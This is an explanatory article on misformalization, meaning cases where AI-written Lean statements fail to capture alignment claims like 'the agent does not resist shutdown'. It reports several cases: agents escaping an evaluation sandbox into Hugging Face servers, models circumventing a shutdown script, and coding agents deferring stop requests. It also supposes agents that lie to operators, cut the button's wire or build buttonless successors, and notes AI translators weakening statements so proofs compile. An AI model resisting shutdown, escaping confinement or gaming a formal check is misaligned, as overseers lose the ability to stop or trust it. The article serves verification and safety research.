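# Misformalization: when an AI-written formal statement does not say what the alignment claim says

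## What a proof assistant certifies and what it leaves unchecked

A proof assistant is software that mechanically checks proofs. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. Mathematicians use proof assistants to verify arguments too long or delicate for a human referee. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would like the same certainty about claims such as "the agent does not resist shutdown". Someone must first translate such a claim from ordinary language into the formal one. If the translation changes the meaning, the software may still accept a proof of it, but that proof establishes a different claim. A misformalization is a formal statement that the proof assistant accepts as well formed but that differs in meaning from the informal claim. A formal statement with the same meaning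 is faithful.

### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Users of Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, have built a shared library called Mathlib, whose contents human experts review. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives its size as nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code. Anyone who writes a new statement can use those definitions, so a number theorist does not have to define "prime" again. An alignment claim usually needs terms like "agent" and "shutdown", which its author has to define.

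A theorem in Lean can be very short. This one is adapted from an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap_parts (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The word `theorem` opens the declaration, and `swap_parts` is its name. The name doesn't affect the meaning, and Lean would have accepted the theorem just the same if it were called `agent_accepts_shutdown`. `(A B : Prop)` means "let A and B be propositions", with the colon standing for "of type". The colon after the bracket means "then the following holds". `A ∧ B → B ∧ A` means "if A and B, then B and A", where `∧` is "and" and `→` is "if … then". The sign `:=` ends the statement and begins the proof. Lean treats a proof of an "if … then" as a function that turns any proof of the first half into a proof of the second, and the last line is such a function. `fun h` takes a proof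 of "A and B" and names it `h`. `h.left` is a proof of A and `h.right` is a proof of B, and `=> ⟨h.right, h.left⟩` returns them in the opposite order.

The article also proves the statement in two ways, once in small steps and once by calling `grind`, an automatic search procedure. All the proofs count equally. To know what the theorem means, a reader needs only the part before `:=` and the definitions of the terms in it.

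However the author writes the proof, Lean turns it into a proof term, a complete expression like the `fun` line above. The kernel, a comparatively small program inside Lean, then checks that term against the statement and accepts or rejects it. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, describe the kernel as trusted and the proof terms as untrusted. Untrusted here means that the kernel applies the same check whether a term comes from a professor or from a language model with a record of cheating.

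Until recently, people wrote formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long, according to Hales. Autoformalization, the translation of informal text into a formal language by an AI system, can produce much longer proofs in far less time. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had produced in 11 days.

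*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, a survey of 81 papers by Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, separates two criteria for a correct formal translation. The goal is semantic equivalence, which means that the formal text keeps the parts of the meaning that matter for the task. Because informal language is ambiguous, no program can simply compute equivalence, so a validation criterion serves as a practical check in its place. One of the survey's examples is a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. An early AI system, Codex, correctly translated this for the proof assistant Isabelle as the assumption that f has the property, followed by the goal "False". The researchers who ran Codex scored its output partly by textual overlap with a human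 translation, but a text can overlap heavily with the right answer and still have the wrong meaning. They also read selected outputs, which is reliable but slow.

### From informal claim to verdict

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces how a problem in ordinary language becomes a score on a theorem-proving test, and marks the kernel's check as the "trust boundary". An alignment claim goes through much the same steps, but the result is a conclusion about safety rather than a score.

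| Stage | In the shutdown example | What vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal claim | "The agent does not resist shutdown" | People who know what they want to rule out |
| Formal statement | Lean definitions of the agent, of shutdown and of resisting, and a statement that uses them | Lean checks only that the text is well formed; people must judge the meaning |
| Proof | A proof term, perhaps millions of lines long | Nothing yet |
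| **Kernel verdict** | **Accept or reject** | **The kernel: this proof establishes this formal statement** |
| Conclusion | "We have proved that the agent does not resist shutdown" | People, who must compare the conclusion with the formal statement |

A case from mathematics shows how little "well formed" guarantees. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Here is a flawed attempt at it, adapted from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean:

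```
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all", and `ℕ` is the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. So a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, since 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still compiles the definition, but no proof of it can compile, so anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover the error. Trying to prove the statement would not reveal an error in the other direction, such as an extra assumption that makes the statement trivial.

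The last row of the table can fail too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached, and by Xena's count the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" will probably assume the kernel checked more than it did.

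In mathematics, a finished proof can be evidence that the formal statement is a good translation of the intended theorem. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose known proofs fill many volumes. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully. The post argues that Axiom's success in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable when mathematicians already believe the theorem, because a garbled definition would most likely have made the statement false. The argument does not carry over to alignment, because nobody knows beforehand that the agent does not resist shutdown. If the real claim is false or very hard to prove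 while a garbled version is easy, a quick proof should make people more suspicious of the statement.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. In the first, a faithful formal statement already exists, and the AI only has to turn a written proof of it into Lean; the task is done when Lean accepts the result. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and statements, and preserve the meaning throughout. Success at the first task does not show that the written proof is correct, because the AI can prove the theorem by a different argument. The paper reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This matters less for a safety claim than it might seem, because whoever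 relies on the theorem needs it to be true and to have the right meaning, but does not need any particular proof of it.

More troublingly, they show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). But this kind of limit applies to a method that must work for every text, so careful people may still be able to settle what one given statement means.

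### Why alignment researchers want machine-checked theorems

If AI systems do much of the work on AI safety, people will receive long technical arguments from systems whose own alignment is in doubt. A formal proof is one of the few things that people can accept from such an author. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a proposer that may use any statistical method to find candidate proofs and a verifier that still settles each one correctly. People then only have to read the statement, but that may still take considerable effort. Xena reports that a pending Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib just to state it. An alignment claim that defines its own agents and environments could also be long.

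There is also something that proofs can do and tests cannot. Let P be a program, and let Viol(P, x, s) mean that P, run on input x for s steps, has done a forbidden thing. Kang and Kim define the safety of P as

Safe(P) := ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

that is, for every input and every number of steps, no violation. Each test settles one pair of x and s. However many tests P passes, they leave the other pairs open. A proof can cover them all, usually by way of an invariant: a property that P has in every starting state, that no single step of P destroys, and that is incompatible with a violation. By induction on the number of steps, no run then ever reaches a violation. Kang and Kim's example of what tests miss is the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, under evaluation in an isolated environment, got out of it and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI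 had tested and validated the environment. The agents got out by combining weaknesses that no test had covered.

*Relevant limited AI*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, describes an extreme version of the idea, a "Provability Oracle" that can output only formal proofs. The AI sits in a shielded box and receives theorems from outside. Its proofs go to a simple verifier whose exact code it does not know. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not, then discards the proof, so no text composed by the AI reaches a human reader. As long as the AI cannot hack the verifier, an output of 1 gives people trustworthy knowledge that the theorem is provable.

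Yudkowsky and alexei use the oracle to illustrate an unsolved problem. They write that nobody has stated a plan that could save the world given only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable, and that the oracle would not stop anyone from building less restricted AI. The natural question to ask it seems to be whether a theorem stating that some powerful AI design is safe can be proved. The usefulness of the answer would then depend on whether people had stated the theorem correctly. If they let the AI write the statement too, they would reopen the channel that the box was meant to close.

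A broader programme, "guaranteed safe AI", dates from 2024. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects. A verifier then provides an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate is therefore only as informative as the specification and the world model, and people or AI systems have to write both.

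### Four conditions for a safety proof

Suppose the kernel has accepted a proof of Safe(P). Kang and Kim list four other conditions that the proof does not establish but that must hold before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe.

1. The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only genuine proofs.
2. The theory in which the proof takes place is consistent, meaning that its axioms and rules do not lead to a contradiction.
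3. The definitions are adequate, so that Safe(P) means what people mean by safety.
4. The mathematical model matches the system, so that the deployed system can do nothing that the model cannot.

In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, and the developers fixed them. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that was behind a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Users can now recheck their work with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of these comes with a proof of its own consistency, which assumes that the set theory used in the proof is consistent.

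Some such assumption is unavoidable, since by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. For safety statements, though, consistency is enough, because a consistent theory cannot prove a false one. If the theory proved Safe(P) but Safe(P) were false, some input x₀ would produce a violation after some number of steps s₀. The theory could confirm that run by calculation, so it would also prove the negation of Safe(P) and be inconsistent. Every proof in the theory relies on the same assumption, and logicians have studied it for a century, so it is a much smaller worry than a safety claim about a new program.

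Misformalization is an error in the definitions. A Lean certificate shows that P meets a formal specification, but not that the specification means "no escape" or "no resistance to shutdown". Formal statements in mathematics can also fail to capture the intended meaning, so measurements from mathematics are of some use here.

A mismatch between model and system has no counterpart in pure mathematics, where nothing is deployed. Kang and Kim explain that in the July incident, the tests modeled the package registry, a service from which the agents could download software, only as a way to fetch packages. On the real servers, the registry could also be made to send requests of its own. A proof that the tested model was safe would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the agents from escaping.

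The shutdown claim can go wrong in either way. Suppose the Lean definition of "resists shutdown" covers an agent that blocks the off switch but not one that talks its operator out of pressing it. This is a misformalization, and even if the model fits the system in every detail, the system may still do what people meant to exclude. Now suppose the definition covers both kinds of resistance, but the model omits the deployed agent's ability to copy itself to another machine. The statement then has the right meaning, but the model does not match the deployed system.

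Some failures could be classed as either a misformalization or a mismatch between the model and the system. If the model contains no operator, no definition written in terms of that model can mention persuading one, and whether to blame the definition or the model is partly a matter of taste. Kang and Kim's division splits a similar case: they place the formal definition of a violation among the definitions, but the rule for which real events count as violations in the link between model and system. In practice, different evidence exposes the two failures. A reader can find a misformalization by comparing the Lean file with the informal claim, without ever seeing the system. Finding a mismatch requires examining the system itself, and once it is deployed, an adversary can do that as well as its owner.

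## Deciding what the informal claim means before translating it

We can compare a formal statement with an informal claim only if the informal claim has one meaning, and even a single line of mathematics may have two. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026), a set of university course notes on Lean, discusses the claim that the integral of (sin x)/x from 1 to infinity exists. If "integral" means the limit of the integrals from 1 to R as R grows, the claim is true. If it means the Lebesgue integral, the claim is false, because a Lebesgue integral exists only when the total area is finite, counting area below the axis as positive. Lean accepts both versions as well formed, and nobody can call either one a mistranslation until the author explains which integral they meant.

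Professional mathematicians leave such things unexplained too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes AnnalsChallenge, a project in which the team spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers in a leading journal. To their surprise, papers in some fields were hard to formalize directly because they relied on conventions that experts know but do not write down. Some mathematicians assume without saying so that a function or a set is measurable, which roughly means regular enough for sizes and probabilities to make sense. Others use a word that has several definitions. A "solution" of a differential equation can be classical, with all the derivatives in the equation, or one of several kinds of weak solution, which need not have them. The definitions in a paper do not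 always settle which meaning is intended, and when the team could not tell, they asked the paper's authors.

They also found theorems that are false as printed. One gives an upper bound containing the logarithm of a quantity ℓ but omits the condition that ℓ is at least 2. When ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the inequality fails. A specialist would probably assume the condition without noticing, but Lean checks the statement exactly as written.

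Deciding what an alignment claim means is harder, because textbooks offer a short list of definitions for "solution", but no such list exists for "resist" or "manipulate".

### Four readings of "the agent does not resist shutdown"

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine an agent with a shutdown button and list ways in which a capable agent might get around it. It could disable the shutdown code, physically block the button, manipulate the programmers into not pressing it, or build new agents without buttons. How much of this does "does not resist shutdown" exclude? There are at least four readings:

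- **Button reading:** the agent never disables the button.
- **Probability reading:** the agent never lowers the chance that someone presses the button.
- **Operator reading:** the agent neither lowers that chance nor influences the person who decides whether to press.
- **Successor reading:** the operator reading holds for the agent and for every agent it creates.

The button reading needs the fewest definitions. The agent can be a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation. The environment needs a button that is either working or broken, and resistance is any action that breaks it. An agent that lies to its operator so that nobody presses the button satisfies this reading but violates the probability reading.

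For the probability reading, the environment also needs probabilities, and the author has to choose a baseline, because "lowers" means lower than something. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Write p(Pr; a) for the probability of a press after the first action a. An action a⁻ then lowers the chance of a press if

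p(Pr; a⁻) < p(Pr; a\*),

where a\* is a default action. If the default is to do nothing, and operators tend to switch off idle machines, an agent lowers the chance of a press simply by being useful. Soares and colleagues use this inequality, together with the condition that a⁻ is worse than a\* for the agent's ordinary task, to model one kind of manipulation. They warn that the two conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation in general. An agent might, for instance, take extra trouble to make a new subagent safe, and so reassure the programmers. The probability reading forbids this harmless behaviour. On the other hand, it allows the agent to cut the wire behind the button where nobody can see, which the button reading forbids. The operator is as likely to press as before, but pressing now does nothing.

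The operator reading requires a model of a person, with beliefs and a way of making decisions, and a definition of influence that excludes ordinary messages. This reading forbids an agent to misbehave on purpose to get the operator to press the button, whereas the probability reading allows this because it raises the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues show that an agent may do harm to get someone else to press the button if its designers make shutdown too rewarding and it cannot press the button itself.

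Before formalizing a claim about shutdown, one has to decide whether it forbids the agent from ever causing its own shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, starts from a formulation in which the agent must not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. Thorstad drops "or cause" because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. For example, an agent that warns its operator about a dangerous fault in itself, hoping to be switched off, violates the original formulation but not Thorstad's.

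Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, avoid defining influence directly. Their definition partly requires the agent to ensure that the human is "vigilant", meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. Hiding a danger from the human can violate this condition. But Carey and Everitt point out that the agent can still manipulate people about other things. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. Vigilance also depends on the human as much as on the agent, so the same agent can meet the condition with one operator and fail it with another.

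Carey and Everitt's definition concerns what the agent does and what follows from it, whereas Soares and colleagues wrote that the agent must not "attempt" to manipulate. A clumsy lie that the operator sees through is an attempt, but it may have no effect on the operator's decision. Carey and Everitt prefer their version partly because people can test it without access to the agent's internals. Someone worried about what the agent will do once it gets better at lying may want the version that rules out attempts.

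The successor reading needs a definition of creating an agent. The definition has to settle whether a successor can be a script that the agent schedules for next week, or a copy of the agent that somebody else downloads. It also has to cover an agent that copies itself, since the original then satisfies the reading only if the copy does, and the copy only if its own copies do. An agent violates this reading, but can still satisfy the first three, if it builds an assistant and designs it to lie about when people should press the assistant's own button.

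Published formalizations may not match any of the four. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) models shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it enters them. Roughly, an agent does not resist shutdown if it reaches a safe state soon enough, or with high enough probability. The basic definition includes no button or operator. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can meet this definition and still resist for a while, even by improperly influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

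### Writing the claim down

A person who wants to formalize the shutdown claim can start by listing its terms and writing a sentence or two about each. The ten-point checklist in Ma's notes includes the objects, their types, the quantifiers, the hidden assumptions and the edge cases. The entry for "shutdown" should specify what has to have stopped before the agent counts as shut down, because a stop at one point may leave the agent's activity running elsewhere, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*. Perez also observes that the European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, but leaves open who may stop the system, when they may do so and what a safe state is.

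The next step is to write test cases, which are short, plain-language descriptions of behaviour, each with a verdict. They should include both behaviour the claim ought to allow and behaviour it ought to forbid. The author has to use judgment to fill in the last column of this table.

| The agent … | Button | Probability | Operator | Successor | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| secretly cuts the wire behind the button | forbids | allows | allows | allows | forbid |
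| lies to the operator so that nobody presses | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbid |
| misbehaves on purpose so that the operator presses | allows | allows | forbids | forbids | forbid |
| builds an assistant that lies to protect its own button | allows | allows | allows | forbids | forbid |
| makes a new subagent safe, which reassures the operator | allows | forbids | forbids | forbids | allow |
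| builds an assistant that has no button | allows | allows | allows | allows | forbid |
| keeps working after the operator has pressed | allows | allows | allows | allows | forbid |

All four readings give the wrong verdict in the last two rows. An assistant without a button cannot lower the chance that someone presses one, so it satisfies even the successor reading. None of the readings requires the agent to stop when the operator presses the button, which Soares and colleagues list as a separate requirement. Anyone who translated one of these readings directly into Lean could have ended up with a valid proof about an agent that never shuts down.

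Experiments with real systems are a good source of borderline cases. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded sessions of coding agents. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's signature, and postponing counts as non-compliance. In sessions recorded from real developers, 1.4% of responses were non-compliant. Among the non-compliant responses whose stated reasons were classified, 18.5% came from agents that agreed to stop and asked for no delay, but chose the "defer" action anyway. Whether that is resistance depends on the claim being formalized. Biyani and colleagues also planted unauthorized stop requests in files that the agents were reading. Stopping was the wrong response to these requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. The allowed cases should therefore include an agent that ignores a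 stop request from a stranger. Because the experimenters send every request themselves, this kind of test can show whether an agent obeys, but it would miss an agent that talks its operator out of asking.

Confusion can also look like resistance to shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which models solving mathematics problems learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. The resistance disappeared when other researchers told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by asking for the next problem. An author who wants the claim to cover only agents that understood the request has to include that condition.

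A concrete case can also decide between two definitions that look equally good. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that translates programmers' English into checkable assertions about code. When two plausible translations remain, Monty finds an input on which they differ and asks the programmer what should happen there. In one example, about inserting an element into a list, the two candidates differed only when the element was null (no object at all). The full method, which also filters candidates automatically, raised a small model's accuracy from 75% to 91.6% on one set of assertions. In the experiment, a program with access to the right answers replaced the human programmer, so the result does not show how well people answer such questions.

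The author should also record what the claim deliberately leaves out, because later readers can't otherwise tell whether an omission is a mistake. Thorstad, for example, explicitly sets aside deception and the repair of broken safety measures. The shutdown claim might leave out power failures, stolen copies of the agent, and the agent's influence on the operator's other decisions.

Quantifiers are easy to overlook because English expresses them in small words. "The agent" can mean one particular program, every program that a certain training method produces, or just some program. The last reading is easy to satisfy. Gunter and colleagues mention an agent that tries to shut itself down immediately, which is fairly safe but not very useful. This is one reason Soares and colleagues and Thorstad both add that the agent should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

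No agent satisfies the button reading in every environment, because whatever action the agent would perform first, there is some environment in which that action happens to cut the wire to the button and disable it. The author therefore has to specify a class of environments, as Thorstad does by restricting the problem to "circumstances C". "Never" can also be too strong. Gunter and colleagues note that a language model usually gives every possible output some tiny probability, so they allow a safe policy to fail with small probability.

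"Stops when asked" has two versions that are easy to confuse. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 that the agent and any subagents have shut down. Carey and Everitt define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where "do" means that we make the request happen, whatever would have happened otherwise. Their weaker version is

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0,

which means that, as things actually go, no request is ever ignored. An agent that makes sure nobody ever asks satisfies the weaker condition, even if it would ignore a request.

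After all this, the claim could look as follows:

> In every environment on the attached list, with probability at least 0.999, this agent behaves as follows. If an authorized operator were to press the button at any time, the agent and every program it has started would stop within ten seconds. Until an authorized operator presses the button, the agent keeps it working, does not deceive the operator about anything relevant to pressing it, and does not deliberately provoke a press. Every agent it creates has a button and meets the same conditions.

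This gives the intended verdict in all seven rows. "Deceives" and "deliberately" still need definitions, and they will probably be the hardest words to formalize in Lean. But a reviewer who receives a Lean version can now check it against the seven cases and the list of exclusions.

### A theorem about resolving ambiguity

Could an AI system do this work alone, for any text? Bastounis and colleagues prove that for one kind of ambiguity, no algorithm can. In their example, a textbook gives a list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with integer coefficients, in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. For a particular e, the book defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which

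pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

The remark uses only school algebra, but "the least n" presupposes that such an n exists. No such n exists for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. Then rₑ does not exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark, although a careless translation can still compile.

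The theorem is that if k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every e whether nₑ exists. This is so even if the algorithm can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The proof converts programs into polynomials. By a famous theorem about polynomial equations, for each program there is a polynomial that has a solution at n exactly when the program stops on input n, and nine unknowns are enough. For that polynomial,

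nₑ exists ⟺ there is an input n on which the program runs forever.

The oracle can determine whether the program stops on a given input, but confirming that it stops on every input would take infinitely many questions, which is roughly why the oracle does not help enough. Bastounis and colleagues construct increasingly hard problems of the same kind, one for each level of an infinite hierarchy, by adding more alternations of "for all" and "there is" to the definition of nₑ. When they write that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, they mean any problem at a finite level of that hierarchy.

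The theorem applies only to a translator that is an algorithm and that must return, for every text in an infinite family, either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It does not cover a translator that may also answer "I don't know", which could in principle be right whenever it does give an answer. "Ambiguity" here means only that a description may not refer to anything, so the theorem does not cover words with several meanings.

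For a single claim, the translator has to settle only one case rather than an infinite family. That case can still be very hard, because any sound set of axioms that a computer can list leaves the existence of some particular nₑ undecided. (Otherwise, a program could decide every case by searching for proofs.) If the author is available, she can spare the translator the question by adding the existence of nₑ as an assumption, or by specifying what rₑ is when there is no such n. The phrase "the default action" in the probability reading carries the same kind of presupposition, and the author can name the action. An assumption that something exists needs checking, since a false one could make the theorem hold trivially.

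The shutdown claim is hard to translate mainly because "resist" has several meanings. A halting oracle would not help with that, because people have to decide which behaviour they want to rule out. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for a system that translates thousands of texts with nobody to ask. Such a system would need to be able to leave some of them untranslated.

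## The ways a formal statement can miss its claim

Even when the author has written the claim carefully, the Lean version may differ from it. *Ground False*, an audit of benchmarks (collections of test problems) for AI mathematicians, classifies such errors by whether anyone can prove the statement, how strong it is compared with the original, and what caused the error. Someone deciding whether to rely on a proof should probably look at strength first, because it largely determines whether anybody will notice the mistake.

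### What happens to a wrong statement

Let C be the claim and F the formal statement. F is too weak if C implies F but not the reverse, and too strong if F implies C but not the reverse. "Implies" means here that a short argument leads from one to the other. In ordinary logic a true statement follows from anything, so any two theorems would count as equally strong. A vacuous statement is true only because its assumptions can never all hold, which makes it so weak that it has no content. F can also be false, or it can be about something else, in which case neither C nor F implies the other.

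| F is … | Example, where C is "the agent stops when its operator presses the button, and keeps the button working" | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| too weak | The agent keeps the button working | Somebody proves it, and readers believe all of C |
| vacuous | The agent stops after a press, in a model where nobody ever presses | A quick proof, whatever the agent is like |
| too strong | C, and the agent also stops when a stranger presses | If F is true, a proof of it establishes C too; if not, nobody can prove it |
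| false | The agent keeps the button working in every conceivable environment | Attempts at a proof fail |
| about something else | The agent stops when it has finished its task | A proof or a disproof, neither of which bears on C |

People who try to prove a false statement usually discover the error, as with the flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the statement wastes time but rarely misleads anyone. It can still do damage if somebody disproves it and reports that the informal claim has failed, since developers might then abandon a good design. A false statement is more dangerous when it is assumed to be true. Lean lets an author declare a statement as an axiom, or write `sorry` in place of its proof, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that later code can then cite the statement as a proven fact. A prover (an AI system that searches for proofs) may be able to derive a contradiction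 from the false statement, and can then use the contradiction to prove any safety theorem.

When a formal statement is weaker than its claim, proving it produces no error to investigate, because the kernel correctly accepts the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an example from a well-known list of problems by Paul Erdős. The formal version of problem 124 was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover, found a trivial proof. Mathematicians then had a reason to look again, because an open Erdős problem is not supposed to have a trivial proof. People have little idea how hard a new alignment claim should be to prove, so an easy proof may not make them suspicious.

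The way people use AI translators can make weak statements more common. Bastounis and colleagues point out that an AI whose only goal is code that compiles could easily change a claim's meaning to achieve it. Even without this tendency in the AI, weak statements can accumulate through selection. If a team generates fifty translations of a claim and keeps only those a prover can prove, it removes the false translations but keeps the weak and vacuous ones.

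### Missing assumptions and dropped conclusions

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort translation errors into four groups. Specification errors leave something out or add a wrong constraint. Formalization errors misstate something that is there. The other two groups are wrong domains or definitions, and problems caused by Lean's own encoding, such as its arithmetic. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into 28 categories, ranked so that an error matching several gets only one label. The shorter list is enough for a person reading a statement.

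The effect of an omission depends on which part of the theorem is missing. Most theorems have the form "if A, then B". Dropping part of B weakens the theorem. For example, a 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about triangles and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the widely used Lean version has only the inequality. Dropping part of A strengthens the theorem, because it then covers more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore get missing assumptions the wrong way round when they describe specification errors in general as making a statement weaker and easier to prove.

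One of their main examples comes from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. It concerns a linear map T from a vector space V to a vector space W. The null space of T is the set of vectors that T sends to 0. The exercise is to show that, if V is finite-dimensional, it has a subspace U that meets the null space only in 0 and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the theorem needs this assumption, but the theorem is true without it. By the axiom of choice, every subspace has a complement, so we can choose U to be a complement of the null space. Every v in V is then a sum u + k, with u in U and k in the null space, so T(v) = T(u) + T(k) = T(u), and T maps U onto its whole range. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise. It is unfaithful, since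 a prover faces a different and slightly harder problem, but nobody will draw a false conclusion from it.

More often, a missing assumption makes the statement false. One problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad is to show that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, did not assume that the 997 points are different, and if they all coincide there is only one red point. It also paired each point with itself. The midpoint of such a pair is the point itself, so all the original points became red too, which made 1,991 easier to reach. Adding the missing assumption without fixing this second error would have made the statement true but weaker than the original problem. The corrected version fixes both errors.

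Omitting a condition after "there is" weakens a statement. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is, roughly, a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p, and the one-element subgroup is always normal.) In the Lean version, p can be any natural number, so the theorem is trivial: p = 1 works, with the one-element subgroup. Requiring p to be prime would not be enough, because 5 does not divide 312 and p = 5 therefore gives the one-element subgroup again.

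In an alignment claim the omission is likely to be inside a definition. Here is a narrow definition of resistance, where π is a policy and `∃` means "there is":

```
def Resists (π : State → Action) : Prop :=
  ∃ s : State, π s = cutWire

theorem no_resistance : ¬ Resists agent := ...
```

The theorem is a version of the button reading, so an agent that lies to its operator can still satisfy it. Because "not" stands in front of `Resists`, every kind of resistance missing from the definition makes the theorem weaker. But if the definition leaves out an exception, such as cutting the wire during maintenance that the operator ordered, the theorem becomes stronger, and perhaps false. So a reviewer who finds a gap in a definition has to check how the theorem uses it before deciding whether the gap makes the theorem weaker or stronger.

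### Quantifiers

A quantifier is a phrase like "for all" or "there is". Replacing one with another can change a claim completely:

```
theorem deployed_safe : Safe deployed := ...
theorem some_policy_safe : ∃ π : Policy, Safe π := ...
```

The first theorem is about the system people will use. In the second, "the agent" means "just some program", which is easy to satisfy. An AI translator could plausibly produce the second from a sentence such as "we show that a safe policy is possible", and a reader could then quote it as a result about the deployed system.

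The order of quantifiers matters as well. These two lines contain the same words:

```
∀ e : Env, ∃ π : Policy, SafeIn π e
∃ π : Policy, ∀ e : Env, SafeIn π e
```

A formal statement can miss its claim by putting the quantifiers in the wrong order. "For every environment, there is a safe policy" lets the policy depend on the environment, so there could be one policy for hospitals and another for banks, each disastrous in the other place. "There is a policy that is safe in every environment" requires a single policy, which is what a developer needs before releasing one agent to everybody. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the standard example from calculus, the definition of a limit, where for every ε > 0 there has to be a suitable δ. If the translator puts δ first, one δ has to work for every ε, and hardly any function satisfies the definition.

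"Infinitely many" is easy to get wrong because Lean code often expresses it indirectly. On the Lean users' chat forum, Voss (2025) examined a formal version of the statement that, for any real number α, infinitely many pairs of positive integers p and q satisfy |α − p/q| < 1/q². The Lean code required a suitable pair for each positive n, but not a different pair for each n, so the same pair could be used every time. Requiring q to be larger than n would have fixed this. A claim that an agent passed tests in a thousand environments can be misformalized in the same way. If the formal version requires only that for each n up to 1,000 there is an environment in which the agent passed, passing in one easy environment satisfies it.

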